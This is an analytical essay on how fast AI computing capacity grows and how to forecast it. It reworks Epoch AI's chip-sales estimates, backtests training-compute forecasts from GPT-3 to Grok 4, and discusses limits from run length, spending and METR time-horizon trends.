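The record of AI chip sales is far shorter than that of computing prices, and growth has been much faster. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown 3.3x per year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, Josh You estimated growth of 2.5x per year since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Most of the difference comes from the starting date and was already visible in the January data.

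### One line through a surge

The table published with the January result lists sales by chip and quarter. Adding up its rows gives these totals:

| Quarter | All makers in the table (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| Last quarter of 2022 | 91,000 | 77,000 |
| Last quarter of 2023 | 534,000 | 450,000 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | 1,903,000 | 1,238,000 |
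| Third quarter of 2025 | 3,892,000 | 2,373,000 |

Nvidia's sales hardly grew during 2022. Over the next year total sales grew by a factor of 5.9, doubling every 4.7 months. Epoch AI links the surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100 chip. Growth then slowed, and sales in the third quarter of 2025 were 2.9 times those of a year earlier.

A single line averages all three phases. Refitting one to the table's data from the first quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 leaves sales 31% below the line in early 2023, 40% above it a year later and 23% below it at the end. Sales stay on one side of the line for long runs, so the gaps are not random scatter. The final gap matters most for forecasting, because sales were already below the line and the gap was growing. Starting the fit in the first quarter of 2024 gives growth of 2.7x per year, close to the October figure.

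Epoch AI suggests that the signs of a further slowdown since 2024, which are not statistically significant, may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of its July quarter.

A lull before a new generation of chips is plausible because growth was slower before the previous one. Between the first and third quarters of 2024, before Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, the computing power Nvidia sold grew about 21% a quarter, or 2.1x per year. Over the next two quarters it grew 43% a quarter, or 4.2x per year. A fit that ended in September 2024 would have underestimated growth, and one that ended in mid-2026 could too.

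Not every maker slowed down. According to Epoch AI, Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's TPU chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of what all the makers in the January table combined sold in the third quarter of 2025.

### An unfinished quarter

The January table does not quite reproduce the January result. The next table shows what ordinary regression gives for different selections of its rows.

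| Makers | Quarters | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First of 2022 to third of 2025 | 3.9x | 6.1 |
| All | First of 2022 to last of 2025 (partial) | 3.4x | 6.8 |
| Nvidia and Google | First of 2022 to third of 2025 | 3.5x | 6.6 |
| Nvidia | First of 2022 to third of 2025 | 3.3x | 7.0 |
| All | First of 2024 to third of 2025 | 2.7x | 8.3 |

The data for the last quarter of 2025 are badly incomplete. Nvidia's figures stop on 26 October, Google's stop on 2 November, and AMD has no entry. Sales therefore appear to fall from 3.9 million H100-equivalents to 1.5 million. Including that quarter lowers the growth rate from 3.9x to 3.4x.

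Epoch AI's published fit probably included the partial quarter. Including it gives a 90% interval of about 2.9x to 4.0x, which is much closer to the published 2.7x to 4.1x than the interval without it, about 3.6x to 4.2x. The remaining difference could come from revisions, since Epoch AI regenerated many of the estimates on 28 January, after calculating the headline figure.

In a separate analysis of data-centre power, Epoch AI filled the gap by extrapolating Nvidia, Google and AMD sales to the end of 2025 at their average growth rate since early 2024. This is better than treating a partial quarter as complete, but an extrapolated point adds no evidence about growth, so it is simpler to leave the quarter out when estimating a trend.

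### Makers that enter the data in 2024

A second problem is that the makers enter the table at different times, which raises the growth rate. The table includes Nvidia's sales from the start of 2022, Google's from the end of that year, and the other three makers' only from 2024.

| Maker | First quarter in the table | Sales in the first quarter of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
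| Nvidia | First of 2022 | 571,000 | 62% |
| Google | Last of 2022 | 121,000 | 13% |
| Amazon | First of 2024 | 132,000 | 14% |
| AMD | First of 2024 | 55,000 | 6% |
| Huawei | First of 2024 | 45,000 | 5% |

The three late entrants supply about 232,000 of 925,000 H100-equivalents, or 25%. Yet the January page gives their share of chip production in that quarter as less than 10%, and concludes that their absence from earlier years probably has a minimal effect on the growth rate. Their share is also above 10% by chip count and by cost. They account for 32% of the chips in the table and 15% of the cost, even though the table gives no price for some of Amazon's chips.

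Epoch AI marks only the rows for Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips as "More speculative". These chips contribute 48,000 H100-equivalents, and without them the late entrants' share is still 21%. In its notes, Epoch AI also calls the uncertainty intervals for Huawei "relatively unprincipled", because it had no revenue model for the company.

The larger error was in sales of Amazon's newer chip, Trainium2. The January table listed 2.5 million sold in 2024 and 2025, but Amazon then disclosed a total of 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI now estimates that about 300,000 of those were sold in 2024, down from its earlier figure of 500,000. The table had also spread the 2024 sales evenly over the year, although the chip launched late that year. If Amazon sold no Trainium2 chips in the first quarter, the late entrants' share would be 18%. Even if Amazon sold no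 chips of any kind, AMD and Huawei would have 13%.

To see how the late entries tilt the line, suppose that these makers had in fact held the same share of sales since 2022. Their arrival would then raise recorded sales by a factor of 925/693 = 1.34 without any real growth. The effect on the slope follows from the same formula as for overestimated models. The step δ is log₁₀ 1.34, or 0.126 OOMs, and it affects a fraction f = 7/15 of a period lasting L = 3.75 years:

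6δf(1 − f)/L = 6 × 0.126 × (7/15) × (8/15)/3.75 ≈ 0.05 OOMs per year.

That multiplies the annual growth factor by 1.12. The refits agree fairly well, since adding the late entrants to Nvidia and Google raises growth from 3.5x to 3.9x. If the late entrants' share had been 10%, the multiplier would have been 1.04, and "minimal" would have been a fair description.

But part of the step is real. AMD launched its MI300X, which makes up most of its sales in that quarter, only in December 2023, so those sales were new. Amazon's older chips, Huawei's chips and AMD's previous model probably did have unrecorded earlier sales, but together they amount to at most about 99,000 H100-equivalents. A step of that size would overstate annual growth by about 5%, turning 3.7x into 3.9x.

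The partial quarter and the late entrants bias the line in opposite directions, and the two errors roughly cancel. The published 3.3x matches a refit using only complete quarters and only Nvidia, the one maker covered throughout. It is therefore a reasonable average for Nvidia since 2022, but the errors may not cancel in the next update.

A fit that starts in 2024 avoids the step, which is a reason to prefer the October result, apart from the surge. In other work, Epoch AI starts its price-performance series in 2023 because earlier coverage is sparse, and it limited an analysis of who owns AI chips to 2024 and 2025, partly because less than a year of earlier data made the totals unstable.

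Sales estimates are uncertain even for Nvidia, the best-covered maker. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 generation) and three million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are close, but Huang's figures include more Blackwells, which each count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and mostly came late in the period. Scaling both generations to his figures would raise growth since 2024 from 2.7x to about 3.0x per year. His numbers are rounded, and some of the extra chips could be slower Blackwell models, so 3.0x is closer to an upper limit than to a corrected estimate.

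### Sales and the installed total

Growth in the stock of chips can lag well behind a slowdown in sales. In this example, sales grow 6x per year and then 2.5x:

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Total sold so far | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6x | 7 | 7.0x |
| 3 | 36 | 6x | 43 | 6.1x |
| 4 | 90 | 2.5x | 133 | 3.1x |
| 5 | 225 | 2.5x | 358 | 2.7x |
| 6 | 562.5 | 2.5x | 920.5 | 2.6x |

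In year 4, sales growth has already dropped to 2.5x, but the total still triples because sales of 90 are added to a total of only 43, built up when annual sales were much lower. Over the next two years, the total at the start of each year grows relative to that year's sales, and the two growth rates converge. An analyst who looked only at the total in year 4 would estimate a doubling time of 7.4 months, although sales were doubling every 9.1 months.

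The real figures show the same lag. Nvidia and Google's combined sales of computing power grew 3.1x in 2024, while their total sales since 2022 grew 3.6x. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 new computing power grew 2.7x and the world's stock tripled. Reports that capacity tripled in a year and that it is doubling every nine months can therefore both be right.

The example's total grows 7x in year 2 because nothing was sold before year 1. Epoch AI's sales data have a milder version of this problem because they leave out chips sold before 2022. An older Epoch AI series puts Nvidia's installed computing power at 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2021 and 8.5 × 10²⁰ a year later, so nearly 40% of the later figure was already installed before the sales data begin. Nvidia's total grew 5.1x during 2023 if only sales since 2022 are counted, but about 3.5x if the earlier chips are included. By 2025 the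 earlier chips were too small a part of the total to matter.

In the older series, Nvidia's total grew only 1.7x in 2023, and Hopper chips made up a third of it at the end of the year. Under the newer sales estimates, they would make up about two thirds. This disagreement is larger than any difference the choice of curve could produce. The older series also gives a long-run growth rate of 2.3x per year since 2019, or a doubling every ten months.

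### Computing power, chips and agents

The growth rate also depends on the unit. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia and Google's quarterly sales rose from 870,000 chips to 1.8 million, or 1.5x per year. Measured in H100-equivalents, the same sales grew 2.8x per year, because the later chips were faster.

H100-equivalents measure only peak speed, but inference, the running of trained models, also depends on how quickly a chip can fetch a model's parameters from memory and exchange data with other chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes as a comparison of hardware that includes memory and communication between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that hardware can improve much more for inference than its raw speed suggests.

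In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li combined the index with the sales data and calculated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x over the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6x. Both figures cover the same chips, all those sold so far.

If the installed total at the start of that year is set to 1 in both units, the new chips added 1.6 in computing power and 3.6 in agent capacity. Per unit of computing power, they therefore provided 3.6/1.6 = 2.25 times as much agent capacity as the chips already installed. Had they been no better, agent capacity would have grown 2.6x, the same as computing power.

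This also limits how long the gap can last. At the end of that year, the new chips made up 62% of total computing power and 78% of total agent capacity. If later chips had only the same agent capacity per unit of computing power as the new ones, the older chips would soon be a small part of either total, and the two growth rates would converge. Agent capacity can keep growing at almost twice the rate of computing power only if each new generation has another large improvement in memory or communication.

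Which rate to use depends on the question, because computing power more closely tracks what limits a large training run, while agent capacity more closely tracks what limits how many agents companies can run. Agent capacity is a newer measure and depends on assumptions about how agents use a chip, whereas peak speed is listed on a specification sheet.

### Records for single machines and sites

Other series track the largest machine or site instead of the world total. They cover different periods, so their doubling times are not directly comparable with each other or with that of chip sales.

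| Quantity | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 9 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | Since August 2024 | 7 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | Since mid-2024 | 10 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 9 |

The supercomputer trend includes several years before the surge in chip sales, while both data-centre trends begin after it. The two data-centre trends differ because newer chips do more computing per watt. Computing power at the largest site grows about 3.3x per year and power capacity about 2.3x, so computing per watt at the record sites must grow about 1.4x per year.

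The doubling time for record sizes also depends on which site comes first. The data-centre series starts with a Google site of 80,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August 2024, and the record had reached 300,000 by 23 June 2025, a doubling every 5.4 months. Starting three weeks later, when the Colossus 1 data centre reached 100,000, gives 6.1 months. Over the longer period to mid-2026, the doubling time is seven months. This is compatible with a nine-month doubling time for total chip sales, because the largest site can grow faster than sales for a while if companies put a larger share of their chips in one place.

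## From a fitted curve to a forecast

A fitted curve covers only the years in the data, so an analyst who wants a future doubling time has to decide how much of the past trend to extend. Four common methods are to extend the last segment, extend one line through the whole period, average several curves, or forecast the causes of growth separately. In 2020, the choice among these methods could have changed a five-year forecast of training compute by a factor of more than 100,000.

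### The case for each method

Extending the last segment makes sense if the conditions behind current growth are new. Growth in the years when a large model needed only a few GPUs may be a poor guide to growth when companies build their own data centres. If growth changed speed in 2018, including earlier models only biases the estimate of the current rate.

The weakness of this method is that segments end. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on AI forecasting, suggests a default for someone who knows nothing about the causes: expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. One version of this rule gives a trend that is a years old the following chance of surviving another s years:

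P = a/(a + s).

The formula gives the trend in AI progress since 2019 a 22% chance of ending within two years. The growth rate of frontier training compute last changed in about 2018, so it has a 69% chance of lasting another four years. Growth in AI chip sales last changed around the start of 2024, so its chance of lasting another four years is a little over 40%. These figures are only a starting point, because analysts know something about the causes of the trends. But they are a reason to trust a three-year segment less than a nine-year one, even if both fit equally well.

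A line fitted to the whole period has a more precise slope than one fitted to part of it, because it uses more data. It also averages over past surges and slowdowns, and the future will probably contain both. The case for using the whole period is strongest when the forecast covers nearly as many years as the data.

Averaging is for analysts who don't know which curve is right. One way to set the weights is with BIC scores:

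wᵢ = e^(−BICᵢ/2) / Σ e^(−BICⱼ/2).

For Epoch AI's frontier models without the AlphaGo systems, this gives the kinked exponential a weight of 70%, the discontinuous exponential 30% and the simple exponential almost nothing. Averaging their growth rates on the log scale gives 4.4x per year. Averaging the forecasts is riskier, because the highest one dominates. For notable models, BIC gives the hyperbola a weight of 20%. If that curve reaches infinity before the forecast date, the average forecast is infinite too, but a weighted median stays finite.

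Forecasting the causes is the only one of the four methods that can allow for a limit that has not yet affected the data. But it requires a separate forecast for each input, and errors in the inputs multiply. Epoch AI handles this in its projections of the number of large models by giving a conservative and an aggressive scenario for each of three inputs, including investment in the largest training run.

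### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

A backtest applies a method to the data from before some past date and compares the forecast with what happened. GPT-3 is a convenient starting point because it was the largest model in May 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute grew about 4.3x per year between the two, or 4.2x using a slightly higher figure for GPT-3.

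For models published between 2010 and June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x per year among notable models and 6.9x among frontier models. The table projects growth from GPT-3 at these rates and at two others that a forecaster might have taken from the most recent segment.

| Method | Growth per year | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last segment: OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time | 11.5x | 8 × 10²⁸ | 160x too high |
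| Last segment: growth of the record since AlphaGo Zero | 1.2x | 7 × 10²³ | 750x too low |
| Whole period, frontier models | 6.9x | 6 × 10²⁷ | 12x too high |
| Whole period, notable models | 3.2x | 1 × 10²⁶ | 4x too low |
| Average of the two whole-period rates | 4.7x | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6x too high |
| Actual | 4.3x | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

The two worst forecasts come from the last segment. In 2020 a forecaster could have defended either one, depending on whether the segment started in 2012 or 2017. The whole-period lines do much better, but their published 90% intervals were far too narrow. They ran from 2.7x to 3.8x for notable models and from 5.9x to 8.0x for frontier models, and the actual rate lies outside both.

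Averaging gives the best forecast, partly by luck. It helps when errors have opposite signs, as they did here, but nobody in 2020 had a particular reason to weight the two samples equally. Even the average of all four rates, two of which are absurd, is 4.2x.

This is also a single test, and its result depends on the starting model. Compute grew by only about 2.8x per year from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to Grok 4, so extending the 3.2x rate from AlphaGo Zero gives a forecast two to three times too high instead of four times too low. Epoch AI also fitted these rates in 2024, to a database that includes models whose importance became clear only later, so a forecaster in 2020 would have had worse data.

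Epoch AI ran a similar test of its recommended rate of 4x to 5x per year. Extending that range from GPT-3 gives 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. For December 2023 the range gives 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵, and Google's Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10²⁵. The match is good, but both models were in the data Epoch used to derive the rate.

Grok 4 provides a fairer test, since it came out a year after the recommendation. Growth of 4x to 5x per year from Gemini Ultra gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, a range that includes Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶. The last segment of the kinked fit gives 4.9 × 10²⁶, the BIC-weighted average 5.2 × 10²⁶ and the whole-period line 7.1 × 10²⁶. All of these are close, but 19 months is too short to separate good methods from bad ones, since even the old rates of 3.2x and 6.9x would have missed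 by only about a factor of two.

Forecasting from a single company's models is riskier. Each new GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, its main training stage, to continue that pattern. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without a jump of that size.

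### Splitting growth into its causes

Epoch AI split the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into three parts, fitting a separate line to each on a log scale.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x |
| Length of the training run | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x |

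The first three rates multiply to 3.65x, less than the 4.17x in the last row, mainly because of missing data. Developers may disclose the number of chips but not the training time, or the reverse, so each rate comes from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27x per year, and the difference from 4.17x is not statistically significant. Utilisation also grew about 1.1x per year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had an estimate.

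The split depends slightly on the sample. Chip speed grew 1.6x per year in data starting in 2017, compared with 1.4x in data starting in 2018. The number of chips accounted for nearly half of the growth among the five largest models, compared with two fifths among the ten largest.

The best test of a forecast built from causes concerns the world's stock of chips. Dean (2025) wrote *Compute Forecast* as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Dean expected computing power per unit of chip area to grow 1.35x per year and the area produced to grow 1.65x, which together give about 2.25x. The 1.65x came from the two tightest parts of the supply chain, advanced packaging (joining processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected raw capacity in both to double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make.

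Dean's forecast put the stock at 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Dean's total counts production, so it is fairer to compare it with sales, and the forecast was about 10% too low.

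Dean forecast the total more accurately than the growth rate. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and expected the stock to grow 2.1x in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which implies a starting point of about 6.7 million. Dean's starting level was therefore too high and the growth rate too low. These errors nearly cancelled after one year, but they are unlikely to do so for much longer. If the stock keeps growing at 2.6x a year, the rate measured in the year to mid-2026, it will reach 52 million by the end of 2026, well above Dean's forecast of 40 million.

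### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer that starts a long run commits to the algorithms and hardware available at the start. Suppose that these improve together at a continuous rate g, and that the model must be ready by a fixed date. A run of length L has to start L years before that date, so its useful computation is proportional to

L × e^(−gL).

The first factor is the extra time, and the second is the loss from using older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3x per year and hardware price-performance 1.35x, g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

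Epoch AI's estimate of the limit is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The largest language models' training runs have lengthened by 1.4x per year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the limit in about May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). Faster progress would lower the limit. If algorithms improved 6x per year, the best length would be under six months.

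Without the 1.53x per year from longer runs, the 4.17x trend falls to 2.7x per year, and the doubling time rises from six months to eight. The slowdown isn't certain, because developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites. Both cost money, so the forecast then depends on budgets.

### When spending stops rising

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, follows the budget for the largest training system. GPT-4's system in 2022 had about 24,000 chips and a speed of 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A site planned for 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips and about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Speed would therefore grow roughly 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x per year.

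Price-performance accounts for only about 1.4x of that, and larger budgets account for the rest. The cost of a leading system rises from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post treats $140 billion as borderline plausible and $770 billion as out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, and its doubling time lengthens from under seven months to about two years. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

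One commenter replied with a model much like Dean's, but based on chip production instead of budgets. After the slowdown, production would still grow 1.3x per year and hardware would improve 1.2x per year, for a combined 1.56x per year and a doubling time of 19 months. The commenter thought falling chip margins might explain part of the difference, but the post's author calculated that removing the margins would save less than three of the 22 years. The author was also wary of treating such gains as extra, since much of the long-run improvement in chips may come from one-time gains.

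The commenter's point about production seems sound, because the price-performance trend may change when demand stops growing. But even 1.56x is far below the current rate. The newer estimate of 1.49x per year for AI chip price-performance falls between the two figures.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow before money ran out, because larger projects take longer. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost at once, but a data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, during which investors wait to see whether the last increase paid off. At 2.2x per year, OpenAI's stock of compute would have reached a trillion dollars in about 2030, or about 2035 with longer lead times. The delay is five years only if the lead times accumulate from step to step, since adding one year for each factor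 of ten would delay the date by less than two years.

These lead times have exceptions. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. A company could also grow its training compute faster than its total compute for a year or two by putting a larger share of its chips into training.

So far, spending has not slowed. Epoch AI reports testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Companies' investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it grew 70% a year, as the largest cloud companies' investment has done, it would match today's world output in about nine years. Spending growth therefore has to slow at some point, but this calculation gives only the latest possible date, and the slowdown could come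 much earlier.

Individual companies face a closer limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was growing about 4x per year. If the two companies started from a 20% share and grew at 4x per year while the world's total grew at 2.6x, they would need all the world's AI compute in less than four years. Their growth would then have to fall to the world's rate, unless the world's rate rose. A line fitted to the leading companies' past compute does not reflect this limit.

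### From compute to the length of tasks

Errors in a compute forecast carry over into forecasts of what AI can do. The usual measure of AI's abilities is METR's time horizon. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if METR predicts it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, linked this trend to compute. They assumed that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If compute and the horizon have both grown at constant rates, then

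future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth),

with all the rates continuous. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. In OpenAI's history the two grew at almost the same rate, so their doubling times are roughly interchangeable. If compute growth fell to 1.4x per year, a tenfold increase in task length would take almost seven years instead of two.

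For a less extreme case, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then be able to do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach that point seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that level later, so more of the progress towards it happens after growth has slowed.

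As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because algorithms barely differ within each family. On log scales, the horizon rose almost in a straight line with training compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. The rise flattened somewhat among the largest models. Allowing for this made the delays longer, from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

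Later results bear on the assumption of proportional growth, though nobody can test the projected slowdown until it begins. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x per year in 2024 and 2025, somewhat faster than before. Under the proportional model, that would shorten the doubling time from seven months to six, but 135 days is less than four and a half months. Compute therefore seems to explain only part of the acceleration, although the 2025 figure covers less than a year and includes other companies' models.

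The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up AI research without more compute, which now looks like its weakest assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (interval 1.3x to 3x), and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the findings rule out the strongest claims that compute limits progress, but not a limit that takes effect later. A compute slowdown could therefore still delay AI's ability to complete long tasks, but the seven-year figure is less secure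 than it was in 2025.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) replaces METR's curve with a sigmoid, an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling, fitted to METR's data for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, falls on 6 June 2025. The paper presents this as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

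A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which makes the curve easy to test. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. If the curve passed close to that point, its ceiling was below five hours. METR had already published a result of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but it was not among the 15 models. In February 2026 its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

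The fitting method contributed to the failure. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon instead of its logarithm, so a few recent models largely determined the curve. The sigmoid's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its line to logarithms, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions more generally that a sigmoid looks like an exponential before growth slows, and that small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

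Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, with separate sigmoids for basic ability and for reasoning. It stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off, so later results test its plateau, but Opus 4.6 did not. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

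The plain exponential also did badly. Extending GPT-5's horizon at one doubling every seven months gives about four hours for February 2026, a third of the horizon measured for Opus 4.6. The comparison is not exact, because METR (2026) had just revised its tasks, increasing the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Another forecast, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one, put the best horizon at 24 hours by the end of 2026. The leading model had reached half that by February. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

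Even if time horizons are measured well, equal proportional increases in them may not reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This uneven difficulty cannot explain the fast growth since GPT-5, because that growth took place above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length.

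Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is different. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures for its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also found that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. Four months is short, so Naam's comparison is better evidence about the level of the horizon than about its growth rate. A forecaster who goes from compute to real work still has to estimate two conversions, and neither has a stable, well-measured rate.

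### What to report with a doubling time

A reader can judge a forecast much more easily if the analyst reports four things with it:

1. **Several curves.** At a minimum, these are a simple exponential and one with a break. A superexponential curve belongs in the set if there is a feedback loop that could drive it. The analyst should give each curve's forecast as well as its fit.
2. **Several periods and samples.** If moving the start by two years, or switching from notable to frontier models, changes the forecast more than the published interval allows, the interval is too narrow.
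3. **A break rule, chosen before fitting.** It should give the minimum number of points on each side, the improvement in fit needed to accept a break, and how the test allows for the search.
4. **A backtest over the same horizon as the forecast.** A five-year forecast needs five-year tests, preferably from several starting dates, using only data available at the time.

A report on frontier training compute might leave out the AlphaGo systems, give growth of 4.2x per year since 2018 and 5.3x since 2010, and state the rule used to choose the break. Forecasts from rates fitted to data from before June 2020 missed the compute of the largest known run of 2025 by factors of four and 12, in opposite directions. Neither the 4.2x nor the 5.3x rate allows for the limits on run length and spending, so the report would add a third rate of about 2.7x per year for the case where runs stop getting longer.
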